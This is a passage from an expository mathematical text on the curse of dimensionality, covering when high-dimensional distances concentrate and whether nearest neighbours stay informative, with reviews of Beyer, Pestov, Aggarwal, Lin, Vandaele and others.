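Both sums run over $d^2$ pairs of coordinates. If the coordinates are independent, only the $d$ terms with $i=j$ in the numerator can be nonzero, and the fraction falls as $1/d$. To keep it from falling, the covariances must add up to order $d^2$, so a sizeable share of all pairs must be correlated. A chain in which each coordinate depends mainly on its neighbours has only about $d$ substantial terms, which is too few.

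Shared hidden factors can supply enough. In the simplest model of this kind, one factor $y$ influences every coordinate, and each coordinate adds its own independent noise:

$$x_i = a_i y + \delta_i.$$

For the Euclidean distance, the relative variance then tends to

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(y^2)}{\left(\mathbb{E}[y^2] + \dfrac{\sum_i \mathbb{E}[\delta_i^2]}{\sum_i a_i^2}\right)^2}.$$

Suppose $y$ and the noise are both standard normal, and a share $r$ of the coordinates have $a_i=1$ while the rest contain only noise. The limit is then $2/(1+1/r)^2$, which equals 0.5 if every coordinate contains $y$, 0.22 if half do and 0.017 if a tenth do. If the number of coordinates containing $y$ stays fixed while the total grows, $r$ goes to zero and the distances concentrate. Adding measurements therefore preserves contrast only if enough of the new ones depend on the same underlying causes as the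 old ones.

Durrant and Kabán also dispute the conjecture that the number of hidden factors has to be small. In one simulation they increased the number of independent factors along with the number of coordinates, up to 1,000 of each, and found no concentration. But because they drew all the coefficients between 0 and 3, so that none were negative, every coordinate contained much the same sum of the factors, and a single direction carried about three-quarters of the variance. When they made the factors' coefficient vectors orthogonal (at right angles), the distances did concentrate as they added factors. Their example shows that the number of factors alone doesn't determine whether distances concentrate, and it fits the idea that a few directions must dominate to prevent concentration.

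Their comparison of real data sets supports this. In a data set on adenocarcinoma (a type of cancer) with 9,857 gene-expression measurements, for every sample, half of the others were within 1.3 times the distance to its nearest neighbour. Distances between research papers, represented by counts of 13,649 words, were far more spread out. Durrant and Kabán suggest this is because most genes are irrelevant noise for a given disease, whereas few words are irrelevant to a text. But there were 25 tissue samples and 1,740 papers, and a query's nearest neighbour tends to be closer in a larger collection, so part of the difference may be due to the number of examples rather than noise.

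### Concentration of measure

Pestov, in *On the geometry of similarity search*, derives near-equal distances from the concentration of measure, a general fact about high-dimensional spaces, without requiring a sum over coordinates. Ting and Zhu (2021), in *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel*, quote the mathematician Michel Talagrand's summary of this fact, which is that a quantity is essentially constant if it depends smoothly on many independent random influences and not too much on any one of them.

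To make this precise, take any set that contains at least half of the probability and enlarge it by including every point within distance $\epsilon$. The concentration function $\alpha(\epsilon)$ is the largest share of probability that such an enlarged set can still leave out. In many spaces, including high-dimensional spheres and cubes with distances rescaled to keep their typical size constant, it is exponentially small:

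$$\alpha(\epsilon) \le C_1 e^{-C_2\epsilon^2 d}.$$

A function is called 1-Lipschitz if its values at any two points differ by no more than the distance between those points. The value of any such function is within $\epsilon$ of its median except on a share of at most $2\alpha(\epsilon)$ of the points.

The distance to the nearest neighbour is a function of this kind. If the query moves by $t$, its distance to each data point changes by at most $t$, by the triangle inequality, so the smallest of those distances also changes by at most $t$. Almost all queries therefore have nearly the same nearest-neighbour distance. For standard normal queries and unscaled distances, at least 95 per cent of queries have a nearest-neighbour distance within 1.96 of the median, for any data set in any dimension. With a million normal data points in a thousand dimensions, this range is about 38.6 to 42.6.

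This alone does not show that the other data points are equally far away. Pestov next considers the ball around each data point that contains half of all queries, and assumes that its radius $R$ is about the same for every data point. The distance to a single data point is 1-Lipschitz too, so almost all queries lie at a distance close to $R$ from it. Could the median nearest-neighbour distance $M$ still be much smaller than $R$? For that, balls of radius $M$ around the $n$ data points would have to cover half of the queries. But each ball contains at most a share $\alpha(R-M)$ of them, so

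$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\,\alpha(R-M)},$$

and this number is exponentially large in $d$ for any fixed gap $R-M$. With fewer points, $M$ must be close to $R$, and the nearest neighbour is hardly closer than the rest.

Pestov's full theorem also covers larger data sets. For almost every query, the ball around it with radius $1+\epsilon$ times the nearest-neighbour distance contains either the whole data set or exponentially many of its points. Even a query that is far from many points can therefore have a huge number of near-ties for its nearest neighbour. The argument fails when the data and queries lie on a line or plane embedded in many dimensions, because their concentration function does not shrink as coordinates are added.

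### A fixed and a growing number of points

Beyer's theorem keeps $n$ fixed while $d$ goes to infinity. If $d$ stays fixed and $n$ goes to infinity instead, the distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks to zero at any query where there are data, and $D_{\max}/D_{\min}$ grows without limit. A real data set has one value of each, so we must compare $n$ with $d$ to judge whether either limit describes it. Durrant and Kabán note that Beyer's theorem holds however large $n$ is. This is correct for every fixed $n$, but the theorem does not extend to an $n$ that grows arbitrarily fast as $d$ increases.

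The bound $n\,RV_d/\delta^2$ already allows some growth. With independent coordinates $RV_d$ is proportional to $1/d$, so $n$ can grow at any rate slower than $d$. Giannella's proof, which allows any growth slower than exponential, replaces Chebyshev's inequality with a sharper one. For a point spread uniformly over the unit cube, the chance that its squared distance from a given query strays from the mean by more than a fraction $\delta$ is at most

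$$2e^{-\delta^2 d/72}.$$

If the data have some other density on the cube, with maximum $\beta(d)$, this chance is at most $\beta(d)$ times as large. Allowing for all $n$ points again multiplies the bound by $n$. If both $\beta(d)$ and $n$ grow more slowly than any exponential in $d$, the product still goes to zero.

Giannella's proof does not assume independent coordinates, but its limit on the density excludes much of the data whose distances keep their contrast in high dimension. For example, it excludes points that all lie in a thin layer around a plane, because the density inside the layer has to rise exponentially with $d$.

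### Measuring the contrast of a data set

The farthest point is often an outlier, which makes $D_{\max}/D_{\min}$ an unsteady measure. He, Kumar and Chang (2012), in *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search*, compare the nearest neighbour with an average point instead. Their relative contrast is

$$C_r = \frac{\mathbb{E}[D_{\text{mean}}]}{\mathbb{E}[D_{\min}]},$$

where $D_{\text{mean}}$ is a query's average distance to the data and both expectations run over queries. A value of 1 means that the nearest neighbour is no closer than a random point. For independent coordinates, He and colleagues derive the approximation

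$$C_r \approx \left[1+\sigma'\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac1n+\Phi\!\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma'}\right)\right)\right]^{-1/p},$$

in which $\sigma'$ is the square root of the relative variance of $D^p$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The contrast rises with $n$ and with $\sigma'$, but when $\sigma'$ is small even a huge increase in $n$ adds little.

For a million normal points in a thousand dimensions, $\sigma'$ is 0.045 and the formula gives 1.13, while the more exact calculation gives about 1.10. The formula overshoots mainly because its $\sigma'$ includes variation in the query's position, which raises or lowers all the distances together.

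He and colleagues measured the contrast of four collections of 95,000 image descriptions each. SIFT describes the edges in a small patch of an image, and GIST describes the overall layout of a scene. Visual-word counts record how often each of 10,000 typical patches occurs. The Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences between coordinates instead of their squares.

| Description | Dimension | Non-zero coordinates | Contrast, Euclidean | Contrast, Manhattan |
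|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT | 128 | 89% | 4.23 | 4.78 |
| GIST | 384 | 100% | 1.78 | 1.83 |
| Colour histograms | 1,382 | 2.7% | 4.81 | 3.19 |
| Visual-word counts | 10,000 | 2.4% | 1.66 | 1.90 |

Dimension is a poor predictor of these values. Colour histograms have ten times as many coordinates as SIFT and a higher Euclidean contrast. For 384 independent uniform coordinates, the formula gives 1.16, well below the 1.78 of the GIST data. The predictions by He and colleagues were much closer when they replaced the number of coordinates with the number of directions that hold 85 per cent of the variance. GIST has 71 such directions, which gives a prediction of 1.87. Colour histograms have only 22, too few for a normal approximation to work well, and the prediction of 8.10 is far too high.

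### Changing the distance

If Euclidean distances concentrate, perhaps another distance would not. Most proposals start from the family

$$\|x-y\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^d |x_i-y_i|^p\right)^{1/p},$$

with the Euclidean distance at $p=2$ and the Manhattan distance at $p=1$. Values below 1 give what researchers call fractional norms, although these violate the triangle inequality. A large $p$ lets the few coordinates with the biggest differences dominate, and a small $p$ spreads the influence more evenly.

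Hinneburg, Aggarwal and Keim (2000), in *What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?*, showed that with independent coordinates the absolute gap between the farthest and nearest $L_p$ distances scales with dimension $d$ as $d^{1/p-1/2}$. The gap grows for the Manhattan distance ($p=1$), stays constant for the Euclidean distance ($p=2$) and shrinks to zero for $p\ge3$. The nearest distance grows as $d^{1/p}$, so the ratio of the gap to the nearest distance falls as $1/\sqrt d$ for every $p$, and the growing gap is not a strong argument for a small $p$.

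The same three researchers went on to fractional norms. Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim, in *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space*, found that for two uniform points and a query at the corner of the cube,

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{D_{\max}-D_{\min}}{D_{\min}}\right] \approx \frac{C}{\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{2p+1}},$$

with a constant $C$ that does not depend on $p$. Moving from the Euclidean to the Manhattan distance raises this contrast by 29 per cent. Letting $p$ go all the way to zero raises it by a factor of $\sqrt5\approx2.2$, enough to offset a fivefold increase in dimension and no more. For a random query in the cube instead of one at the corner, the most that a small $p$ can gain is a factor of about 1.9.

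In experiments by Aggarwal and colleagues, smaller exponents often did better. On six artificial clusters in 20 dimensions, a standard clustering algorithm assigned 99 per cent of the points correctly with $p=0.3$ and 89 per cent with the Euclidean distance. On a data set of musk molecules, the nearest neighbours had the query's label 998 times with $p=0.1$ and 405 times with the Euclidean distance, while randomly chosen points had it 140 times. Aggarwal and colleagues also point out that high exponents give too much weight to noisy coordinates, which could explain these gains even if contrast played no part.

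Damien François, Vincent Wertz and Michel Verleysen replied in 2007 with a formula for any $p$. As He and colleagues restate it, for independent and identically distributed coordinates

$$\frac{\text{standard deviation of distance}}{\text{mean distance}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\cdot\frac1p\cdot\frac{\sigma_p}{\mu_p},$$

where $\mu_p$ and $\sigma_p$ are the mean and standard deviation of $|x_i-y_i|^p$ for one coordinate. The factor $1/p$ seems to promise unlimited contrast as $p$ shrinks. But $\sigma_p$ shrinks in proportion to $p$, and the product tends to the standard deviation of $\ln|x_i-y_i|$, which is an ordinary finite number for most continuous data.

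*Fractional norms and quasinorms do not help to overcome the curse* (Mirkes and Allohibi, 2020) confirmed that fractional norms have higher contrast and that this advantage fades as the dimension rises. In its tests of $k$-nearest-neighbour classifiers, higher contrast did not mean better classification, and the worst norm differed between databases.

Tyukin, Grechuk and colleagues (2025) showed in *When fractional quasi p-norms concentrate* that, for a broad class of data, choosing a smaller $p$ for each higher dimension does not stop distances from becoming nearly equal. If the coordinates are independent and identically distributed, rarely extreme and rarely very close to zero, the chance of a given relative deviation from the typical length falls exponentially with $d$, at a rate no lower than a positive constant that is the same for all $p$.

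The exception is data in which a coordinate has a positive probability of being exactly zero. As $p$ approaches zero, $|x_i|^p$ approaches 1 for every non-zero coordinate and remains 0 for the others, so the sum approaches the number of non-zero coordinates. Raising the sum to the power $1/p$ then magnifies small differences. At $p=0.01$, a vector with 51 entries equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0 is about seven times as long as one with 50 such entries.

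This restores the contrast, but only between vectors with different counts. Tyukin and colleagues warn that when there are more points than dimensions, many points must share the same count, so their lengths fall into a limited number of groups. In their simulations, replacing the exact zeros with 0.001 brought the concentration back.

### Isolation Kernel

Ting and Zhu propose the Isolation Kernel, a measure of similarity that depends on the data set. To build it, they draw a small random sample of $\psi$ data points and divide the space into cells, each containing the locations nearest to one sampled point. They repeat this $t$ times with fresh samples. The similarity of two points is the share of these divisions in which both fall into the same cell.

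Each point thus gets a code, the list of the $t$ cells that contain it. By symmetry, a random point is equally likely to fall into any of the $\psi$ cells, in every dimension. Ting and Zhu therefore conclude that two random points have identical codes with probability at most $1/\psi^t$. The probability is actually at least $1/\psi^t$, because cells of unequal size make a match more likely. For example, with two cells on a line, two uniform points share a cell 58 per cent of the time rather than 50. Still, with many divisions, two different points will rarely have the same code.

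One test, on two clusters of 1,000 points in up to 10,000 dimensions, measured how many points lay within 0.5 per cent of the nearest neighbour's distance. With the Gaussian kernel the number rose with dimension, while with the Isolation Kernel it stayed at one almost throughout. With fractional norms it began to rise only at about 1,000 dimensions.

A method can tell points apart without showing which are similar. Giving every point a random code, for example, would separate them, but their nearest neighbours would be meaningless. The Isolation Kernel still uses ordinary distance to decide which sampled point is nearest, so it turns small differences in distance into clear differences in cell membership. This helps if the small differences reflect how similar the points are. Ting and Zhu report that, across ten data sets, the average precision of the five nearest neighbours rose from 77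 per cent with Euclidean distance to 84 per cent with the Isolation Kernel. It rose from 63 to 88 per cent on a collection of newsgroup posts with 1.4 million coordinates, but was 93 per cent with either measure on images of handwritten digits.

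## Is the nearest neighbour still informative when distances are nearly equal?

Researchers disagree about whether a nearest neighbour is useful when it is only 1 per cent closer than a typical data point. Some argue that the choice is then arbitrary, because a slight change in the data would make a different point the nearest. Others reply that the size of the gaps matters less than whether closer points are really more similar.

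### The case that "nearest" loses its meaning

Beyer and colleagues, who proved conditions under which distances become nearly equal, call a query unstable if most of the data lie within $1+\epsilon$ times the distance to the nearest neighbour. They give two reasons to distrust such a query. First, someone who looks up the nearest city to save on travel gains almost nothing if every city is about equally far away. Second, the distances may be inexact, because of numerical error in the stored positions or a crude measure of distance, such as one taken from a flat map of the Earth, so the true nearest neighbour could be any of a large number of points.

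Later writers often repeat the conclusion without the conditions it depends on. *SunBURST* (2026), a paper on Bayesian computation, concludes that nearest-neighbour search "becomes arbitrary" in high dimension. *Navigational Thinking as an Emerging Paradigm of Computer Science* (2026) says that distance "ceases to be a useful carrier of meaning" once all distances are nearly equal.

Levin (2026), in *Epistemology of Generative AI*, turns this into a philosophical claim. Generative models represent words and images as embeddings, vectors with hundreds or thousands of coordinates. Levin argues that knowledge based on closeness stops working in such spaces, and that direction takes its place. The argument rests on the law of cosines,

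$$\|x-y\|^2 = \|x\|^2+\|y\|^2-2\|x\|\|y\|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. Random vectors in high dimension have nearly equal lengths and are nearly at right angles, so almost all squared distances are close to $2d$. Against this background, Levin says, even a small departure of the cosine from zero is a strong signal.

But the same formula shows that the distance carries that signal too. If both vectors have length $\sqrt d$, the formula reduces to $\|x-y\|^2 = 2d(1-\cos\theta)$, so the distance falls as the cosine rises, and the two measures rank neighbours identically. In 768 dimensions, a common size for embeddings, the cosine between random vectors has a standard deviation of 0.036, so a cosine of 0.2 is 5.5 standard deviations from zero. The corresponding distance is 35.1, compared with a typical 39.2 and a standard deviation of 0.7, so it stands out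 just as clearly. The rankings can differ only when the vectors have different lengths. Cosine ignores those differences, which helps if they are noise and hurts if they are meaningful.

Levin also relies on the idea that meaningful data lie on a smooth surface where "nearby points represent similar meanings", which requires short distances to remain informative. The paper acknowledges that its results describe a limit and assume normal, independent coordinates, which real embeddings only approximate.

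### How large a disturbance changes the answer?

Whether a slight disturbance changes the nearest neighbour depends on the kind of disturbance. In the earlier example of a million normal data points in a thousand dimensions, the nearest neighbour is at about 40.6 and a typical point at 44.7. The second-nearest point is on average about 0.17 farther away than the nearest. Adding an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each coordinate of the query changes this gap by only about $\sigma$, even though the whole error has length $\sigma\sqrt d$, because only the part of the error along the line joining the two neighbours affects which is closer. The two neighbours do not readily swap places until $\sigma$ reaches about 0.17, a sixth of the data's standard deviation in each coordinate.

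In 100,000 dimensions the contrast is much lower, but the gap between the first two neighbours is still about 0.17, and the same error per coordinate is needed to close it. The lower contrast has therefore not made the ranking more sensitive to errors of this kind.

Other errors do more damage. An error that points from the nearest neighbour towards the second-nearest can swap them with a total length of only about 0.17. A 1 per cent error in each computed distance amounts to 0.4 in a thousand dimensions and 4.5 in 100,000, which is enough to reorder the nearest few neighbours in both cases. Beyer and colleagues' worry is therefore justified for errors that grow with the distance.

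The nearest neighbour can be stable and still carry little information about the query. Across the thousand coordinates, the correlation between the two is about 0.13, so the neighbour's coordinates account for less than 2 per cent of the variation in the query's. The nearest neighbour is useful only if the data have some structure that independent coordinates drawn from a single distribution lack.

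### Clusters and overlapping classes

Clusters are the simplest structure that preserves the contrast between near and far points in any dimension, provided the query falls inside a tight cluster. Beyer and colleagues also exempt queries that match a data point exactly or almost exactly, but near matches become harder to find in higher dimensions because each added coordinate contributes a small difference to the distance.

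The nearest neighbour can be informative even where the contrast disappears. Suppose the data come from two classes. Within each class the coordinates are independent and normal with variance 1, and the class centres are a distance $\Delta$ apart. For a query from one class, the squared distance to another member of that class averages $2d$, and the squared distance to a member of the other class averages $2d+\Delta^2$. The difference between these two squared distances has mean $\Delta^2$ and variance $12d+8\Delta^2$. For large $d$ it is close to normal, so the same-class point is closer with probability

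$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{\sqrt{12d+8\Delta^2}}\right).$$

If $\Delta^2$ grows faster than $\sqrt d$ but more slowly than $d$, the contrast tends to 1, but the nearest neighbour becomes almost certain to have the right class. This happens because the contrast depends on the size of $\Delta^2$ relative to the squared distances, which are of order $d$, while whether the closer point has the right class depends on its size relative to the random fluctuations in those squared distances, which are of order $\sqrt d$.

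In the table, $\Delta^2=d^{3/4}$ and each class has 1,000 points. The class means then differ by $d^{-1/8}$ in every coordinate, which is 0.42 standard deviations in a thousand dimensions and 0.18 in a million.

| Dimension | Farthest distance ÷ nearest | Random same-class point closer than random other-class point | Nearest neighbour has the query's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.58 | 80% | 97% |
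| 1,000 | 1.18 | 94% | 99.98% |
| 10,000 | 1.07 | 99.7% | over 99.9999% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.01 | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

In a million dimensions, all 2,000 points are within about 1 per cent of the same distance from the query, yet the nearest one almost always has the right class. Each coordinate separates the classes less well than before, but the larger number of coordinates more than compensates. The nearest neighbour is also more reliable than a single random comparison, because it is wrong only if a point from the wrong class is closer to the query than all 1,000 same-class points.

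### Relevant and irrelevant coordinates

Most early studies of the curse of dimensionality drew all their data from one distribution. Houle, Kriegel and colleagues (2010), in *Can Shared-Neighbor Distances Defeat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, considered data from several distributions, which is closer to most classification and search problems. They argued that having many coordinates is not harmful in itself. Coordinates in which the groups differ can increase the contrast between distances, while irrelevant ones reduce it. Even when contrast is low, ranking points by distance can separate near points from far ones. In a 2012 survey of outlier detection, co-author Arthur Zimek likewise argued that the signal-to-noise ratio matters more than the number of dimensions.

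Their test data, which the software project ELKI distributes as *Synthetic Data for Shared-Nearest-Neighbors*, have between 10 and 640 coordinates. In some versions all the coordinates are relevant, and in others only half of them or only ten are. Suppose that in such data the class means differ by one standard deviation in each relevant coordinate and not at all in the others, so that $\Delta^2$ equals the number of relevant coordinates. The two-class formula then gives the following chances that a random same-class point is closer than a random other-class point.

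| Dimension | All relevant | Half relevant | Ten relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76% | 65% | 76% |
| 40 | 92% | 79% | 66% |
| 160 | 99.8% | 94% | 59% |
| 640 | over 99.9999% | 99.9% | 55% |

Going from 10 to 640 coordinates makes the ranking almost perfect if they are all relevant, and almost random if only the original ten are. The ranking improves even if only a fixed share of the coordinates is relevant, because $\Delta^2$ then grows in proportion to $d$ and the fluctuations only as $\sqrt d$. If the number of relevant coordinates is fixed, the ratio inside $\Phi$ falls as $1/\sqrt d$. Someone who adds measurements without knowing which are relevant cannot tell in advance which column applies.

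Houle and colleagues also tested shared-neighbour similarity, which counts the nearest neighbours two points have in common. It depends only on how the distances rank, so low contrast alone does not affect it. But if irrelevant coordinates have scrambled the ranking, the count provides little useful information.

### Shell theory

Wen-Yan Lin and collaborators go further and argue that concentration makes the nearest neighbour more trustworthy. *Dimensionality's Blessing* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2018) starts from the fact that the points of a high-dimensional distribution lie in a thin shell around its mean. Because the shells are hollow, two distributions that seem to overlap completely can still be separable.

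Lin (2020), in *Hierarchical Models*, arranged the distributions in a family tree. One source generates all images and branches into sources for animals and vehicles, the animal source branches into cats and dogs, and so on. Within each source, most coordinates are independent of one another. For independent points $a$ and $b$ from sources with means $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ and average variances per coordinate $v_a$ and $v_b$, the law of large numbers gives

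$$\frac{\|a-b\|^2}{d} \approx v_a+v_b+\frac{\|\mu_a-\mu_b\|^2}{d}.$$

Any two points are independent draws from their most recent common ancestor. If that ancestor has average variance $v$ per coordinate, the squared distance between the points is about $2vd$. A branch has a smaller variance than its parent, because part of the parent's variance comes from differences between its branches. Two points with a more recent common ancestor are therefore closer together, and the nearest neighbour is almost surely the closest relative.

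Suppose the variance per coordinate is 1 across all images, 0.8 among animals and 0.6 among cats. The squared distance divided by $d$ is then about 2 between a cat and a truck, 1.6 between a cat and a dog, and 1.2 between two cats. With normal coordinates in a thousand dimensions, the random spread around these values is less than 0.1. Distances concentrate in this model too, but around several separate values, which become easier to tell apart as the number of coordinates grows. The contrast between related and unrelated images therefore persists, which makes this case more favourable than the two-class example.

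In *Distance Based Image Classification*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2022) report shell theory's objection to the usual proof that high-dimensional distances are meaningless. The proof, by Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim, draws all points independently from one source. That amounts to having a single class, which would leave nothing to classify even in low dimension.

This is a good objection to generalising from that model, but it does not affect Beyer's theorem, which allows any distribution, including a mixture of classes. If the squared distance between class centres grows in proportion to $d$, the mixture does not meet the theorem's condition and the distances keep their contrast. If it grows more slowly, as in the two-class example, the theorem applies and the distances become nearly equal, but this does not imply that the nearest neighbour is uninformative.

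The evidence for the family tree is weaker than it looks. Lin tested the predicted relation between the variances of parents and branches on neural-network descriptions of images from eleven categories, such as poodles, sled dogs and domestic cats. Each parent's variance was within about 4 per cent of the average variance of its branches plus the average squared distance from their means to the parent's mean. But when branches are weighted by size, this relation is the law of total variance, which holds for any grouping of any data, so close agreement is expected whether or not a family tree generated the images.

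Lin, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shell theory*, claim that each concept has a shell containing almost all its own instances and almost no others. This does not fit a result in *Distance Based Image Classification*, where a plain nearest-neighbour classifier was fairly accurate but the distance from an image to the nearest member of a class was a poor test of whether the image belonged to that class. Lin and colleagues attribute this to features unrelated to the class, such as background, lighting and pose, which vary from image to image.

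The distance formula shows how both findings can be true. If a query image $a$ has extra variance $u_a$ and a candidate image $b$ has extra variance $u_b$, their squared distance rises to about $(2v+u_a+u_b)d$. Since $u_a$ is the same for every candidate, it doesn't affect their ranking, but it makes any fixed distance threshold unreliable. $u_b$ varies between candidates, so a clean image of the wrong class can be closer to the query than a cluttered image of the right one. Lin and colleagues conclude that shell theory is inadequate as it stands, and they modify the nearest-neighbour method to suppress this noise.

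### When does noise preserve the ranking?

Vandaele, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *The Curse Revisited*, give an exact answer for a simpler kind of noise, in the limit of high dimension. They take three fixed true points $x$, $y$ and $z$, which nobody observes directly. The observer sees each point only after noise has disturbed every coordinate. The noise values are independent, with the same symmetric continuous distribution, variance $\sigma^2$ and a finite fourth moment $\mu_4$ (the average of the fourth power). For Vandaele and colleagues, distances are meaningful if the noisy points probably have the same ranking as the true ones. (Generative models also train on noisy copies, but there the relevant distances run from a noisy point to clean ones.)

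**Theorem.** If the largest difference between the points in any single coordinate grows more slowly than $\sqrt d$, the probability that the noisy $y$ is closer than the noisy $z$ to the noisy $x$ approaches $\Phi(\zeta)$, where

$$\zeta = \frac{\|x-z\|^2-\|x-y\|^2}{\sqrt{2d(\mu_4+3\sigma^4)+8\sigma^2\bigl(\|x-y\|^2+\|x-z\|^2-\langle x-y,\,x-z\rangle\bigr)}}.$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The formula comes from subtracting one noisy squared distance from the other. Noise adds $2\sigma^2d$ to each squared distance on average, and these additions cancel, however large they are. This leaves the true difference, which is in the numerator, plus random fluctuations with mean zero. The first term under the root is the variance due to noise alone, and the second is the variance from noise multiplying the true differences. The total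 is a sum over coordinates, so it is close to normal by a version of the central limit theorem for terms with unequal distributions.

The two-class example is the special case in which $x$ and $y$ are at one class centre, $z$ is at the other, and the variation within classes counts as noise with $\sigma=1$ and $\mu_4=3$. The formula then becomes $\Delta^2/\sqrt{12d+8\Delta^2}$, as before.

If no single coordinate difference exceeds some fixed bound, the squared true distances grow at most in proportion to $d$, and the denominator grows exactly as $\sqrt d$. The outcome then depends on the numerator:

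- If the difference of squared true distances grows more slowly than $\sqrt d$, the probability tends to ½ and the ranking becomes random.
- If it grows faster than $\sqrt d$, with $y$ the truly closer point, the probability tends to 1.
- If it grows in proportion to $\sqrt d$, the probability can settle anywhere in between, depending on the strength of the noise.

Stronger noise raises the dimension at which the limit becomes a good approximation, but it does not change the threshold. When the true difference grows in proportion to $d$ and noise dominates the distances, doubling $\sigma$ multiplies the number of coordinates needed for the same reliability by 16.

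The true distances must therefore grow at least as fast as $d^{1/4}$ for the nearest neighbour to stay informative. If they grow more slowly, their squares grow more slowly than $\sqrt d$, and so does the difference between any two squares, since it cannot exceed the larger one. This holds even if $y$ coincides with $x$. Vandaele and colleagues extend the result to any fixed number of points. If the diameter of the data set grows more slowly than $d^{1/4}$, the probability that a point's true farthest neighbour appears closer than its true nearest neighbour approaches one half as $d$ grows.

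The nearest neighbour can be informative even when the true distances are much smaller than the noise. In $d=10{,}000$ dimensions, normal noise with $\sigma=1$ puts two copies of the same point about 141 apart. If $x$ and $y$ coincide and $z$ is 31.6 away, then after noise is added to all three, $z$ is only about 2.5 per cent farther from $x$ than $y$ is, but the ranking is right 99.7 per cent of the time. This falls to 61 per cent when $z$ is at distance 10, which is $d^{1/4}$, and to 53 per cent at distance 5.

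Independent random data lie exactly on the threshold, because differences between their squared distances grow as $\sqrt d$. For normal data with variance 1 and normal noise, averaging the formula over random triples gives a probability of

$$1-\frac1\pi\arccos\!\left(\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}\right)$$

that the noise preserves which of two points is closer. This comes to 96 per cent for $\sigma=0.1$, 80 per cent for $\sigma=0.5$ and 67 per cent for $\sigma=1$, whether there are a thousand coordinates or a million. Adding coordinates reduces the contrast here without making the ranking any less faithful.

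A search among many points requires a larger $\zeta$ than a single comparison does. For the true neighbour to rank ahead of a million other points with a failure risk of at most about 6 per cent, $\zeta$ must be at least 5.3 against each of them.

### Experiments with three points, a line and two clusters

Vandaele and colleagues tested the threshold by placing $x$ and $y$ at the origin and giving $z$ the coordinates $1, 2^{-1/\alpha}, 3^{-1/\alpha}$ and so on. For $\alpha>2$, the squared distance to $z$ grows as $d^{1-2/\alpha}$, so the threshold is at $\alpha=4$. They added uniform noise between −1.25 and 1.25 and ran each setting 5,000 times. The contrast between the noisy distances tended to 1 for every finite $\alpha$ they tried, but the ranking became random below $\alpha=4$ and reliable above it, as predicted.

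The formula also shows how slowly this happens. For the same noise, it gives the following chances that $y$ remains closer.

| $\alpha$ | Squared true distance grows as | 100 dimensions | 10,000 dimensions | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $\ln d$ | 62% | 52% | 50% |
| 3 | $d^{1/3}$ | 74% | 65% | 50% |
| 4 | $d^{1/2}$ | 84% | 89% | 89% |
| 5 | $d^{3/5}$ | 91% | 99.4% | 100% |
| 6 | $d^{2/3}$ | 94% | 99.998% | 100% |

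By the theorem, the ranking at $\alpha=3$ becomes random as the dimension grows, but in 10,000 dimensions it is still correct about two times in three. A real data set can therefore be far from the theorem's limit.

The next experiment tested whether methods that reduce the number of coordinates have the same threshold. Vandaele and colleagues spaced 25 points evenly along the line from the origin to $z$, added noise in up to 10,000 dimensions and used each method to order the points along a single coordinate. They averaged the results over 100 rounds of noise. The six methods were principal component analysis (PCA), a robust variant of it, UMAP, diffusion maps, Isomap and an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. For all but the autoencoder, adding dimensions improved the ordering when $\alpha$ was above 4 and worsened it when $\alpha$ was below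 4. The autoencoder did not follow this pattern because its training had trouble converging in the highest dimensions.

Correct nearest neighbours cannot explain these results, although Vandaele and colleagues see a direct link between the results and the randomness of neighbours. Neighbouring points on the line are only a twenty-fourth of its length apart. At $\alpha=5$ in 10,000 dimensions, the formula gives only a 50.5 per cent chance that a point's immediate neighbour appears closer than the next point along. Raising this to 90 per cent would take more than $10^{23}$ coordinates.

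PCA can recover the order from far fewer coordinates because it pools all the points. With $n$ points, the variation along the line grows in proportion to $n$, while the noise that could hide it grows only as $\sqrt n$. The threshold is still $\alpha=4$ for both calculations, because both compare a squared true distance with fluctuations of order $\sqrt d$.

This fits the results Vandaele and colleagues got when they varied the number of points at $\alpha=3$. With 50 or 100 points instead of 25, PCA, robust PCA and diffusion maps ordered the points better and kept working up to higher dimensions, though their performance still declined eventually. UMAP did worse with more points, and the results for Isomap and the autoencoder were unclear.

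Vandaele and colleagues tested spectral clustering, which groups points using a matrix of their similarities, on 25 points drawn from each of two balls in 10,000 dimensions. Each ball's radius was a fifth of the distance between the centres, so any two points in the same ball were closer than any two in different balls. Without noise, the method found both clusters perfectly. With standard normal noise, it still did at $\alpha=5$, but it made some mistakes at $\alpha=4$, and at $\alpha=3$ its clusters became increasingly meaningless as the dimension rose.

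The data sets were small and artificial, and Vandaele and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions are hard to check in practice, since nobody sees the true distances or knows for certain which coordinates are irrelevant. The assumption of independent noise is also restrictive. If a change in lighting shifts all the pixels of a photograph together, its effects on the squared distance do not average out, and the fluctuations can grow in proportion to $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$. The true differences would then have to grow as fast to preserve the ranking.

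Their one real example is a set of measurements of 1,770 genes in developing cells, which follow a path that splits into branches. When they linked each cell to its five nearest neighbours using all the genes, some links ran between different branches. There were fewer of these false links when they used PCA to measure distances along only the two directions of greatest variation. In this data set, at least, the full distances were a worse guide to the cells' development than the two-dimensional ones.

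## What happens to nearest-neighbour search and retrieval?

An informative nearest neighbour is useful only if a search can find it without too much computation. The simplest search, a linear scan, computes the distance from the query to every data point, or a billion distances per query for a billion images. An index is a data structure built in advance that lets a search skip most of the data, but exact indexes can skip very little when distances are nearly equal. In high dimension, a few points also appear in the results of very many queries, while others never appear.

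### Ruling out points with the triangle inequality

Many exact indexes rely on reference points called pivots. The index stores the distance from a pivot $p$ to every data point $x$. When a query $q$ arrives, the search computes its distance to the pivot, and the triangle inequality gives

$$\|q-x\| \;\ge\; \bigl|\,\|q-p\|-\|x-p\|\,\bigr|.$$

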